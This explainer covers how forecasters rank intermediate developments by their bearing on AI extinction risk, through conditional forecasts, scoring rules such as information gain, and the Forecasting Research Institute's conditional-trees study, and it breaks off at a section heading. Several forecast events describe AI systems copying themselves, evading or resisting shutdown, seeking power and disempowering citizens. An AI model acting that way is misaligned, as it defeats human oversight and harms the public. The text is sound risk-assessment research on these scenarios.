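# Measuring which intermediate developments are pivotal for how advanced AI turns out

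## What makes an intermediate development pivotal

Advanced artificial intelligence may turn out very well or very badly for humanity, and many things may happen before anyone knows which. A model may pass some threshold of ability, a legislature may restrict how companies train such models, or an AI system may cause a disaster. Since about 2022, a small group of researchers, most of them from the study of forecasting, has tried to measure how much each such event matters, meaning how much the probability of the final outcome should shift if the event happens or doesn't. They draw on experts, practised forecasters, betting markets and, lately, language models. Their aim is to help governments and research funders, who can watch or influence only a few of these events, decide which to focus on.

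### The outcome and the events on the way to it

The measurement starts from an *ultimate question*, U, which is a yes-or-no question about the long-run outcome of interest. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They counted the answer as yes if the human population fell below 5,000 at any time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause.

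An event is pivotal only relative to a stated U. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and described the results in a summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. On existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse without recovery), the skeptical half ended with a median forecast of 0.12% and the concerned half with 20%. On a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. An event that only made powerful AI arrive fifty years earlier could therefore matter a lot for the question about 2100 and hardly at all for the thousand-year one.

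An *indicator event*, written C, is an intermediate development that may or may not happen before U is settled. Many authors call it a crux. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates good and bad cruxes with the question of whether the United States will enter a recession within two years. Whether investment in AI data centers will plateau or contract in the next six months is a good crux, because the event is concrete and bears directly on the economy. Whether the Democrats will win the House is as easy to check but less closely linked to a recession. Whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" is useless, because two people could disagree about the answer given the same figures.

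Repairing that last kind of question is called *operationalization*. The question writer adds a date, a threshold and rules for deciding the answer, which can take some work. One event that McCaslin and colleagues studied began as the idea that AI systems might strip people of ordinary civic powers. In its final form, the event happens if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any one of several listed things, such as freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

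Three kinds of event serve as examples from here on. The first, the capability threshold, is a finding by an independent evaluator, such as the research organization METR, that a leading AI model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The second, the regulatory act, is a law that limits the computing power companies may use to train AI. The third, the major incident, is a large and visible harm done by an AI system, which people in the field call a "warning shot" if it falls short of the catastrophe they fear.

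### Conditional forecasts and the arithmetic that binds them

A *conditional forecast* is the probability someone gives to U on the supposition that C happens, written P(U|C), or that it does not, written P(U|not C). Together with the probability of C itself, these two numbers fix the overall forecast. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example in which a concerned forecaster puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and thinks of a reassuring event with a 20% chance of happening. The forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these two forecasts average to the original 25% (0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%).

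The overall forecast is thus a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so if one answer would lower it, the other must raise it. The more likely answer always brings the smaller shift. Here, an 80% chance of rising 4.7 points balances a 20% chance of falling 18.8. Nobody can coherently expect to become more worried on average, because anyone who did should already be more worried. The absence of an event is also evidence, so the concerned participants in the 2023 study said they would worry less if 2030 came and no evaluator had found the dangerous capabilities described above, because several years of progress would have passed without them.

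The same arithmetic shows why a dramatic event can be a poor thing to watch for. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who directs research at the Institute, explained how the skeptics saw that evaluation. If the evaluator reported such capabilities, the skeptics' risk estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave such a report only about a 1% chance. By the formula, a negative result, which they thought far more likely, would lower their estimate only to 0.091%. Scores of how informative an event is therefore weight the size of each shift by its probability.

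People's first probability estimates are often inconsistent with each other, and some forecasters see this as useful. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who starts with 10% for U, then estimates the probability of a related event and the probability of U with and without that event. These three estimates imply 13% for U. The exercise makes the expert think harder, but it doesn't show which of the four numbers was wrong. The 13% figure is more trustworthy than the 10% only if the conditional forecasts were easier to judge than U itself.

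Forecasts about a capability threshold show both how the formula can be used and how it can mislead. After a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the organizers asked participants how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labor, arrived by 2070. Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, reports the medians. Among *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-run questions, the median rose from 0.225% without the condition to 1% with it. Among experts on AI, it rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who held both superforecaster medians could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, since otherwise the first term of the formula alone would exceed the total. However, the two medians in each pair answer different questions. The original question concerned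 extinction caused by AI, while the later one asked about human extinction with no further details, so some of the rise may reflect other causes of extinction. Medians also describe a group, and they need not satisfy the formula even if each person's forecasts do.

### Three things "pivotal" can mean

People who call an event pivotal may mean that learning of it would change their forecast of U, that the event itself would change what happens, or that someone should act differently because of it. Often all three are true at once, so they are easy to confuse.

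The clearest case of an event that is informative without being a cause came from the 2023 study. Skeptics and concerned participants alike found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A shift of opinion among forecasters does not directly make an AI system more or less dangerous. The Institute's preferred explanation was that participants thought something surprising must have come to light if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds by 2030. The capability evaluation works in much the same way. A report that a model can evade shutdown reveals an ability the model already had, so banning such evaluations would make the alarming report less likely without making the world safer.

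This limits what we can conclude from a ranking built on conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues state that the links in their networks of events may be causal but need not be, and that they did not probe their interviewees for causes. A high place in such a ranking means that an event is worth watching, but it doesn't show whether the event is worth bringing about or preventing.

With a law, the gap can run the other way, and conditional forecasts can fail to show a real effect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of a steep carbon tax. It might work well and still look useless in conditional forecasts, because politicians would adopt it only once Florida was under water and warming had run out of control. A limit on computing power for AI could look useless for the same reason. Anyone who forecasts extinction on the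 supposition that such a law passes must consider why it passed, and a frightening accident is one of the likelier reasons. P(U|C) could then be higher than P(U|not C) even if the law cut the risk substantially. Statisticians call this confounding. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with all else equal, and comparing the answer with a forecast that assumes no such policy. This isolates the policy's effect, but they acknowledge that no later event can show whether the forecasters were right, since nobody will actually impose the policy overnight.

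A major incident is even harder to interpret, because it is both a sign of how dangerous AI is and a cause of later changes in risk, and these may shift the forecast in opposite directions. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented the conditional-trees study online, one chart showed experts rating extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had disempowered citizens in the way described earlier than if they had not. A reader, Will Aldred, found this surprising. Such an incident would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it could also frighten governments and companies into taking precautions, which might lower the risk overall. The researchers acknowledged in reply that only four to six experts had forecast on each event, and said these experts may have thought that this particular kind of incident would provoke little reaction or be hard to recover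 from. In the 2023 study, where the incidents involved mass deaths or great damage, the concerned group expected *lower* risk afterwards, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. With samples this small, the direction of the effect remains uncertain. In either case, the conditional forecast combines the incident's roles as sign and cause in a single number, so it can't show how much each contributes.

An event can also change a forecast a lot without changing any decision. One skeptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance of it call for the same policy response, because both are "too damn high". For that person, news that raised the forecast from 1% to 25% would be very informative but wouldn't change what governments should do. The 2022 tournament gives some evidence that this attitude is common. Experts there put the chance of extinction from AI by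 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, yet when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. So whether the same difference in forecasts matters may depend on the budget.

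A development can also change a decision while barely changing the forecast. Suppose a regulator refuses to license any system whose estimated risk exceeds 0.1%. An event that moves the estimate from 0.09% to 0.11% would lead the regulator to refuse the license. Hadshar adds that if nothing anyone does can reduce the risk, it makes no difference to action whether the risk is high or low. No forecast of U can capture this consideration.

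### Where the measuring began

Forecasting tournaments ask many people to estimate the probabilities of events that organizers can later check, and score the forecasts on accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues observe that for years, research on these tournaments dealt almost exclusively with finding accurate forecasters and improving their accuracy, with little attention to what they should forecast. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that tracking the odds of short-run events helps with long-run risks only if those events really are precursors and point to something people can do. They wanted tournaments to reward people for devising questions as well as for answering them.

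Two small networks of events, with invented numbers, show how a good question differs from a poor one. In the first, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI reaches a high score on a test of software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it does not. In the second, the chance of growth is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series. Question writers should also consider how likely an event is, not only how dramatic. On illustrative figures, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise the danger of human extinction but has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea would raise the danger only slightly but are thousands of times more likely. Good questions should aim for events between these extremes of impact and likelihood.

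The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, made this need clear. It gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and paid them for persuading one another as well as for good forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, and that the participants most worried about AI were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the original tournament report, which found that the forecasters most and least concerned about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators". If two camps expect similar developments over the next few years but opposite outcomes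 by the end of the century, waiting for those years to pass will not show who is right. Someone has to identify the events the camps would learn from, and the tournament had no method for that. McCaslin and colleagues note that experts had commented on its draft questions in a fairly unstructured way, which improved the list without identifying the most informative questions.

The questions resolved so far have not settled the argument either. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But accuracy on the 38 questions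 was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so short-run accuracy gave little reason to prefer either camp's view of 2100. The questions also covered hydrogen prices, carbon capture and bioweapons as well as AI, and a forecaster could do well on most of them without knowing anything about how advanced AI will turn out.

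## Scores that turn conditional forecasts into a ranking

Ranking indicator events requires reducing each event's probabilities to a single number. Researchers have several formulas for this, which can put different events first even when applied to the same forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate question a probability of 10% and holds the following invented views about the three example events. A major incident has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 80%. An evaluator has a 50% chance of finding that a model has crossed the capability threshold, which would raise the forecast to 16%. A binding limit on computing power has a 30% chance of becoming law and would lower the forecast to 4%. By the law of total probability, the forecast would be 9.3% without the incident, 4% without the capability finding and 12.6% without the law.

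### Ratios and their ceiling

The simplest score is the *relative risk*, which compares the forecast after the event with the forecast now:

Relative risk = P(U|C) / P(U)

The relative risk is 8 for the incident, 1.6 for the capability finding and 0.4 for the law. Reassuring events have values below 1, which makes a list ordered by relative risk awkward to read. The law comes last, even though it would cut the risk by a factor of 2.5 and the finding would raise it by a factor of only 1.6.

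The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the event is in futures where U comes true with how probable it is in futures where U does not:

Likelihood ratio = P(C|U) / P(C|not U)

Multiplying the current odds of U by an event's likelihood ratio gives the odds after the event. The forecaster's current odds are 1 to 9, and the 80% forecast given the incident means odds of 4 to 1, so the incident's likelihood ratio is 36. The ratio is 1.7 for the finding and 0.375 for the law.

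Neither ratio takes account of how likely the event is, except through a limit that the arithmetic imposes. C and U together cannot be more probable than U alone, so P(C) × P(U|C) cannot exceed P(U). It follows that

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

and that no relative risk can exceed 1/P(C). The capability finding, with its 50% chance, could at most double the risk to 20%, and only if U were impossible without it. No event with more than a 12.5% chance could match the incident's relative risk of 8. A ranking by relative risk therefore favors improbable events from the start. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to check each answer against this ceiling and to ask forecasters who had broken it to revise. Their results also contain a reversal of the kind one would expect. Among superforecasters, a "warning shot" involving deceptive AI had an average relative risk of 3.2, against 2.5 for a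 question about revenue from deep learning, yet the revenue question ranked higher once the score allowed for probability.

Averaging the likelihood ratio over both answers accounts for probability again but creates a different problem. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared the scores that psychologists had used to judge how well people gather evidence. One of them, *diagnosticity*, takes the likelihood ratio of each possible answer, inverts it if it is below 1, and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each answer. The capability finding scores highest at 2.2, followed by the law at 1.7 and the incident at 1.4. However, an answer that rules out one possibility has an infinite likelihood ratio, so a question with any chance of producing such an answer has infinite diagnosticity. Nelson's computer search for extreme cases found a question with a 7 in 100,000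 chance of giving certainty and almost no other use. It had higher diagnosticity than a question that would let people guess correctly 99.99% of the time. In a list of AI events, any event that could happen only on the way to extinction would rank first, even if its probability were one in a billion.

### The expected size of the shift

Another approach is to ask how far the forecast should move, on average, once the answer is known. The *expected absolute change* is

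P(C) × |P(U|C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U|not C) − P(U)|

The possible rise and the possible fall must balance, so the two terms are always equal and the score is twice the first. The incident scores 2 × 1% × 70 points, or 1.4 percentage points. The capability finding scores 6 points and the law 3.6, so the incident ranks last.

The *expected squared change* squares each shift before averaging:

P(C) × (P(U|C) − P(U))² + P(not C) × (P(U|not C) − P(U))²

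Squaring makes one shift of 70 points count as much as 49 shifts of 10 points. The incident now comes first with 0.0049, ahead of the finding with 0.0036 and the law with 0.0015.

Statisticians call this quantity variance reduction. The variance of a yes-or-no question is P(U) × (1 − P(U)), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. When P(U) is 10%, the variance is 0.09. It would rise to 0.1344 if the evaluator reported that a model had crossed the threshold and fall to 0.0384 if not. The average of those two figures is 0.0864, which is lower than 0.09 by 0.0036, the expected squared change.

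### Entropy and the logarithmic score

*Information gain* is the score that McCaslin and colleagues and the later CruxBench study both adopted, under the name "value of information". It works like variance reduction but measures uncertainty by *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. For a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and a forecast of 10% has 0.469.

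The *logarithmic score*, a rule for grading forecasts, gives these numbers a plainer meaning. When a question resolves, the forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they had given to what actually happened. A forecaster at 10% receives −3.32 if U comes true and −0.15 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes are expensive: someone who had said 0.1% would receive −9.97 if U came true. Before the answer is known, the forecaster at 10% expects to score −0.469 on average, which is the entropy with a minus sign. Entropy is thus the penalty a forecaster expects for not knowing the answer, and information gain is how much smaller that penalty should be after learning about C:

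Information gain = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

The capability finding scores 0.469 − 0.5 × 0.634 − 0.5 × 0.242 = 0.031 bits. The incident scores 0.020 bits and the law 0.014.

There is a second route to the same figure. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a new forecast p′ lies from an old forecast p:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The average divergence across both answers, weighted by their probabilities, equals the information gain, but for a single answer the divergence can differ greatly from the fall in entropy. If the evaluator reports that a model has crossed the threshold, the forecast goes from 10% to 16%. The divergence is 0.025 bits, but entropy rises by 0.165 bits because 16% is closer to even odds and so less certain. If the evaluator does not report this, the divergence is 0.037 bits and entropy falls by 0.227 bits.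 The average divergence and the average fall in entropy are both 0.031 bits. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the divergence with the fall in entropy for a "yes" answer alone, but this doesn't affect their scores, which average over both answers. The difference matters more to Dai and colleagues, who estimate information gain from market prices and can see only the answer that occurred. They prefer divergence partly because it is never negative.

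The rise in entropy is also a philosophical problem. Roche and Shogenji argue in *Information and Inaccuracy* that describing information gain as a reduction in uncertainty conflicts with the idea that more information leaves people better placed. They suggest describing it instead as a reduction in expected inaccuracy, which fits the account based on a forecaster's score.

Dividing the information gain by the gain from learning U itself gives the *share of maximum*:

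Share of maximum = information gain / H(P(U))

The capability finding would resolve 6.5% of the forecaster's uncertainty, the incident 4.3% and the law 3.1%. The division doesn't change any one person's ranking, since every event has the same denominator, but it matters a lot when comparing people. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. Those forecasts have entropies of 0.025 and 0.65 bits. For someone at 0.25%, even learning the outcome with certainty would score less in bits than the capability finding does for someone at 10%.

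### Why the rankings differ

| | Incident | Capability finding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 1% | 50% | 30% |
| Forecast of U if it happens | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Forecast of U if it does not | 9.3% | 4% | 12.6% |
| Relative risk | **8** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | **36** | 1.7 | 0.375 |
| Expected absolute change (points) | 1.4 | **6.0** | 3.6 |
| Expected squared change | **0.0049** | 0.0036 | 0.0015 |
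| Information gain (bits) | 0.020 | **0.031** | 0.014 |
| Share of maximum | 4.3% | **6.5%** | 3.1% |

The incident leads on both ratios because they ignore its 1% probability. It comes last on expected absolute change because that score weights every point of movement equally, and a 1% chance of a 70-point change scores lower than a 30% chance of a 6-point change. Squaring gives larger changes more weight, so the incident's rare 70-point jump outweighs the frequent small ones.

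Information gain also rewards big jumps, which is why the incident scores higher than the law, but it gives more weight to movement near 0% or 100% than to movement in the middle of the scale. The finding could shift the forecast 6 points either way from 10%, but the divergence is about 50% larger for the drop to 4% than for the rise to 16%. Most of the incident's rise from 10% to 80% is in the middle of the scale, where each point counts for less.

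The two leading events also have a difference that the scores don't show. About 98% of the incident's information gain comes from the 1-in-100 case in which it happens, whereas the capability finding would move the forecast by 6 points either way. The incident's score depends heavily on a small probability that is hard to judge. If its chance were 2% instead of 1%, its share of maximum would be 8.7% and it would rank first on every score in the table except expected absolute change.

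### A fixed budget of belief movement

A forecaster will probably learn about many events before U is settled, but the total amount those events can be expected to move the forecast is limited. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) works this out in a model of what makes mystery novels and tennis matches exciting. In the model, a moment is suspenseful if the audience's next belief has a high variance, and surprising if the belief has just moved a long way. A rational audience cannot expect its belief to drift either way, so the expected squared change from each piece of news equals the expected fall in the variance of the outcome. That variance starts at P(U) × (1 − P(U)) and cannot go below zero, so the expected squared changes over any sequence of events add up to at most that amount.

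*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) bases a test of rationality on this equality. An earlier draft illustrates it with two fair coins and a bet that both will land heads. The belief starts at 25%, so the budget is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then moves to either 0% or 100%, and the squared changes total 5/16 either way. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0% and stays there, for a total of 1/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which matches the budget.

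For the forecaster at 10%, the whole budget is 0.09. The incident would use 5.5% of it, the finding 4% and the law 1.7%, if each were the first thing the forecaster learned. The same amount of expected movement can come from likely small changes or unlikely large ones. In the most suspenseful plot that Ely and colleagues derive, every period has the same suspense, but the twists become larger and less likely toward the end. A rare disaster and a run of ordinary evaluations could also account for similar amounts of expected movement.

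The budget is an average, so a single history may exceed it, but it should not do so by much. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational person who starts at 50%, with a budget of 0.25, has less than a 5% chance of making revisions whose squares total more than 5. They also examined the forecasts of over three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement, on average, than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. A score computed from such people's revisions would count some of their overreaction as information.

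Entropy scores have the same kind of limit. If researchers score each event after taking account of the answers already known, the information gains cannot add up to more than H(P(U)), so the shares of maximum cannot total more than 100%.

### Events that overlap

The condition about answers already known matters because events are usually scored alone, as in the table. Suppose two evaluators run the same test on the same model and always reach the same verdict. Each report has a share of 6.5%, but together they still resolve only 6.5% of the uncertainty, because the second repeats the first. With sixteen such reports, the individual shares would add up to 105%.

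Two events can also score higher together than the sum of their separate scores. For example, U might have a 20% chance if exactly one of two rival laboratories builds a very powerful system, since no other system could then keep it in check, and no chance otherwise. If each laboratory independently has a 50% chance of succeeding, P(U) is 10%. Learning about either laboratory alone leaves the forecast at 10%, so each event scores zero. Learning about both moves the forecast to 20% or 0%, which resolves 23% of the uncertainty on average. McCaslin and colleagues call such events "synergistic" and the opposite case "antagonistic", and warn that separate scores don't show which case applies. They suspect that most of the very best questions combine several conditions.

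The three shares in the table add up to 13.9%, but this sum shouldn't be taken as the share of uncertainty the events jointly resolve, partly because a serious incident would probably make a law more likely. Calculating the joint figure requires a forecast of U for every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each event. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters for forecasts under sixteen combinations of four events, and ten events would need 1,024. An alternative is to put the events in a fixed order and credit each with the uncertainty it resolves beyond those before it. The expected total is then correct, but the division of credit depends on the order, so if two reports are identical, the one placed first gets all the credit they would otherwise share.

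### Choosing a score

Reversals like those in the table are common. In Nelson's simulations with random probabilities, the scores disagreed about the order of two candidate questions in 7% of trials. With six candidates, they disagreed somewhere in the ranking in most trials, and with fifteen, in more than 99%. The strongest disagreements all involved diagnosticity or its logarithm. Information gain and expected absolute change never disagreed as strongly with each other. People also seem to disfavor diagnosticity. When Nelson asked 151 students to rank a set of questions designed to separate the scores, 32% gave exactly the order that information gain implies, 27% gave the order that expected absolute change implies, and none gave the order that diagnosticity implies.

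Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, propose a better test of a score than its popularity. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the benefit of the news to someone facing some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when three conditions hold: news never contains a negative amount of information, news that leaves a belief unchanged contains none, and the order in which two pieces of news arrive doesn't change the expected total. A valid measure must also give the same expected total whether people learn two facts separately or together.

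Divergence and squared change pass the test. The fall in entropy from a single answer fails because it can be negative. The absolute change also fails, because its total depends on whether the observer sees the two coins one after the other or both at once, although the observer learns the same thing. The belief moves by an average total of 50 points in the first case and 37.5 in the second. With squared changes, the average total is 3/16 either way.

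Each valid measure gives more weight to some kinds of decision than to others. The simplest kind is a choice between acting and not acting, where acting is worthwhile only if P(U) is above some cutoff. News has value only if it moves the forecast across the cutoff, and that value is proportional to the distance between the new forecast and the cutoff. Only the incident has value at a cutoff of 50%, while at 5% only the capability finding and the law do, because nothing else could lower the forecast enough to stop someone acting. In the example, the finding is the most valuable event for cutoffs between 4% and about 15%, and the incident is the most valuable from there up to 80%.

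Frankel and Kamenica show that, for a yes-or-no question, every valid measure is a weighted sum over cutoffs of this kind. Equal weights give the expected squared change, and weighting each cutoff r by 1/(r(1 − r)) gives information gain. The latter weight is 4 at a cutoff of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. The incident ranks first by expected squared change because it would matter to people with a very wide range of cutoffs, while the finding ranks first by information gain because that measure gives more weight to low cutoffs, where the finding matters most.

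When all the events start from the same forecast, expected absolute change can still rank them for someone whose cutoff equals that forecast, here someone undecided at 10%. For that person, it is exactly twice the value of the news. It fails as a general measure because the cutoff would have to change every time the forecast did.

Most people would take precautions against an outcome such as human extinction well before its probability reached 50%, so the probability thresholds that matter are mostly low. Information gain is therefore a more sensible default than variance, and information gain as a share of its maximum is the better figure for comparing people whose initial probabilities are far apart. This default is only for cases where nobody has specified the decision. A government that would act only if the probability exceeded 20% has more reason to watch for the incident than for the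 capability finding, even though the incident has the smaller share.

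## Conditional trees built from expert interviews

A score can rank only the events that someone has proposed. Public forecasting platforms get most of their questions from users and staff writers, and the popular ones tend to be interesting in themselves rather than as signs of something else. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead held hour-long interviews with experts about what would change their minds on extinction from AI. McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024.

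In each interview, the researchers aimed to produce a *conditional tree*, a simplified network of events leading to U with a probability on every branch. They explain the idea with made-up medical figures. Learning that someone is vaccinated halves their estimated chance of infection, and learning that they have also been exposed then makes infection 3.5 times as likely. Most interviewees understood the idea within about ten minutes, so the method suits experts without training in statistics.

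### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They wanted a mix of views on how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But they found the experts through recommendations from funders and acquaintances, and most were worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers included the superforecasters to represent people who were less worried. Everyone interviewed could win $1,000 if their interview yielded one of the most valuable questions.

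After asking for a forecast of U, the interviewers asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise it the most. Interviewees brainstormed for several minutes, chose their best candidate or joined several with "and" or "or", and said how likely extinction would be if that happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, so that the three events formed a sequence of increasing danger. These dates made little sense to people who expected AGI within a few years, so the interviewers soon let people choose their own. They sometimes asked people who started out very worried for reassuring events instead.

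On average, the event an interviewee picked would have multiplied their forecast by 1.9. However, people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over likelier and duller ones, and the researchers suspect that their own technique encouraged this. The interviewers asked for the largest possible shift, and the 10% floor was the only constraint on probability. They also didn't ask how likely the chosen event was, which they later regretted. Without that number, an event's information gain can't be calculated from the interview alone.

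### From remarks to questions

A team of eight used the interview notes to write the rules for deciding each question's answer, so the experts didn't have to. The team drafted several versions of each question and considered how each version might give a misleading "yes" or "no". They also dropped conditions or moved thresholds when an answer looked too predictable.

The finished question could differ quite a bit from the expert's original remark. One expert's warning sign was that an extinction-level virus is physically possible and that small groups can get the technology to make one. The resulting question depends on what a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists believes by 2030, rather than directly on the facts the expert described. At least 60% of the panel must agree that such a pathogen is possible, or probably will be within 70 years, and at least 30% must agree that someone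 could probably make it for under $5 million. Another question depends on whether Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had defined a class of advanced, planning AI systems, reports at least 90% confidence that one exists.

The interviews yielded 75 questions, although 15 in the published list were never fully written out, a few because they were too similar to others. Compared with 265 AI questions from existing platforms, the set dealt more with alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably do what people intend, and with harms caused by AI. Each topic accounted for 20% of the category labels the team assigned, compared with 12% and 7% respectively for the platforms' questions. One of the study's authors also compared 31 expert suggestions about alignment with the platforms' questions and found only two that an existing question totally or mostly covered, but this result rests on that one person's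 judgment.

### Screening and rating

Careful forecasts on 75 questions would have taken each person about 25 hours, so eight superforecasters first gave snap judgments, spending about a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well made similar judgments on the experts' behalf.

The researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey in July 2023. Eleven came from the interviews, and two were popular questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Most of the eleven had scored well with one or both groups, or seemed likely to reduce disagreement between them, but the researchers drew two at random from the bottom half to check the screening.

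The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, or more than four hours altogether. Eleven concerned experts had less time and each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six of them rated any one event. Respondents gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Their first answers often put the second probability above its maximum, P(U)/P(C), and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers still didn't fit after the survey's automatic check.

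A later survey of seven of the superforecasters covered eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the screening had eliminated. One of the two interview questions received the highest score of all.

### The leading events

The table gives each group's average probability and average share of maximum for nine of the events.

| Event | By | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: share | Experts: chance | Experts: share |
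|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is weak | 2050 | 6% | **6.34%** | not asked | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | **3.55%** | 37% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | **1.68%** | 17% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Panel thinks cheap extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
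| High AI spending, hard alignment, little political attention | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | **10.19%** |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | **14.71%** |
| Machine matches human intelligence (Metaculus) | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 60% | **4.19%** |
| AI makes purchases autonomously on a large scale | 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

For the top event to happen, AI systems must kill more than a million people within a year without any human intending it. A panel must then judge, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%. This wording partly avoids the ambiguity of major incidents, because the precautions a disaster might provoke have already failed. On average, the superforecasters said the event would multiply their forecast of extinction by 23.

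*Administrative disempowerment* is the loss of civic powers described earlier. Besides freezing assets or blocking votes, AI systems can trigger it by restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months, cutting more than 10% of its population off from all or part of the internet for three months, or legally barring more than 5% of its citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year. The event doesn't require deaths or especially advanced AI, and an automated blacklist could be enough. Both groups ranked it first among the events due by 2030.

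The power-seeking event resembles the capability threshold in the earlier example, except that it requires an attempted shutdown rather than an evaluator's report. It occurs if developers try to disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it does something like hack, copy itself, take over a bank account or resist their control. One of the platform questions also asked whether any American government would impose a limit on computing power by 2050. It had a share of only 0.13%, but for the reasons given earlier, a low score doesn't show that such a limit would be ineffective.

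### How the groups differed

The superforecasters, whose average forecast was about 0.25%, learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts, who averaged about 17%, favored questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between the skeptical and concerned participants in the 2023 study.

Experts and superforecasters moved their estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions for the experts' favorite event, that no aligned AGI exists by 2070. The event happens unless some AI system passes tests of knowledge and programming, does well on the best available alignment tests and convinces leading safety researchers that it is truly aligned. For the experts, the event multiplied the risk by 1.5 on average. For the superforecasters it multiplied the risk by 0.8, perhaps because they took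 it as a sign that AGI of any kind had not arrived. The knowledge and programming thresholds are dated. The question's background note gives GPT-3's score of 43.9% on the knowledge test for comparison, and today's models are far more capable, so the answer now depends mainly on the alignment conditions.

The experts' average share was 0.63% for events due by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones. This difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and held when any single question or respondent was removed. The superforecasters' averages differed little, at 1.2% for events due by 2030 and 1.5% for later ones. If the experts are right, most of what they could learn from these events will come too late to help anyone planning for the next few years, which is awkward for a method meant to find early warnings.

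It isn't clear how much of the split comes from expertise and how much from believing that AI is dangerous, because every superforecaster in the survey was skeptical and every expert was concerned. The experts also answered different random sets of questions, so an event could rank higher because the people who happened to rate it give large updates to everything.

### One person in eight

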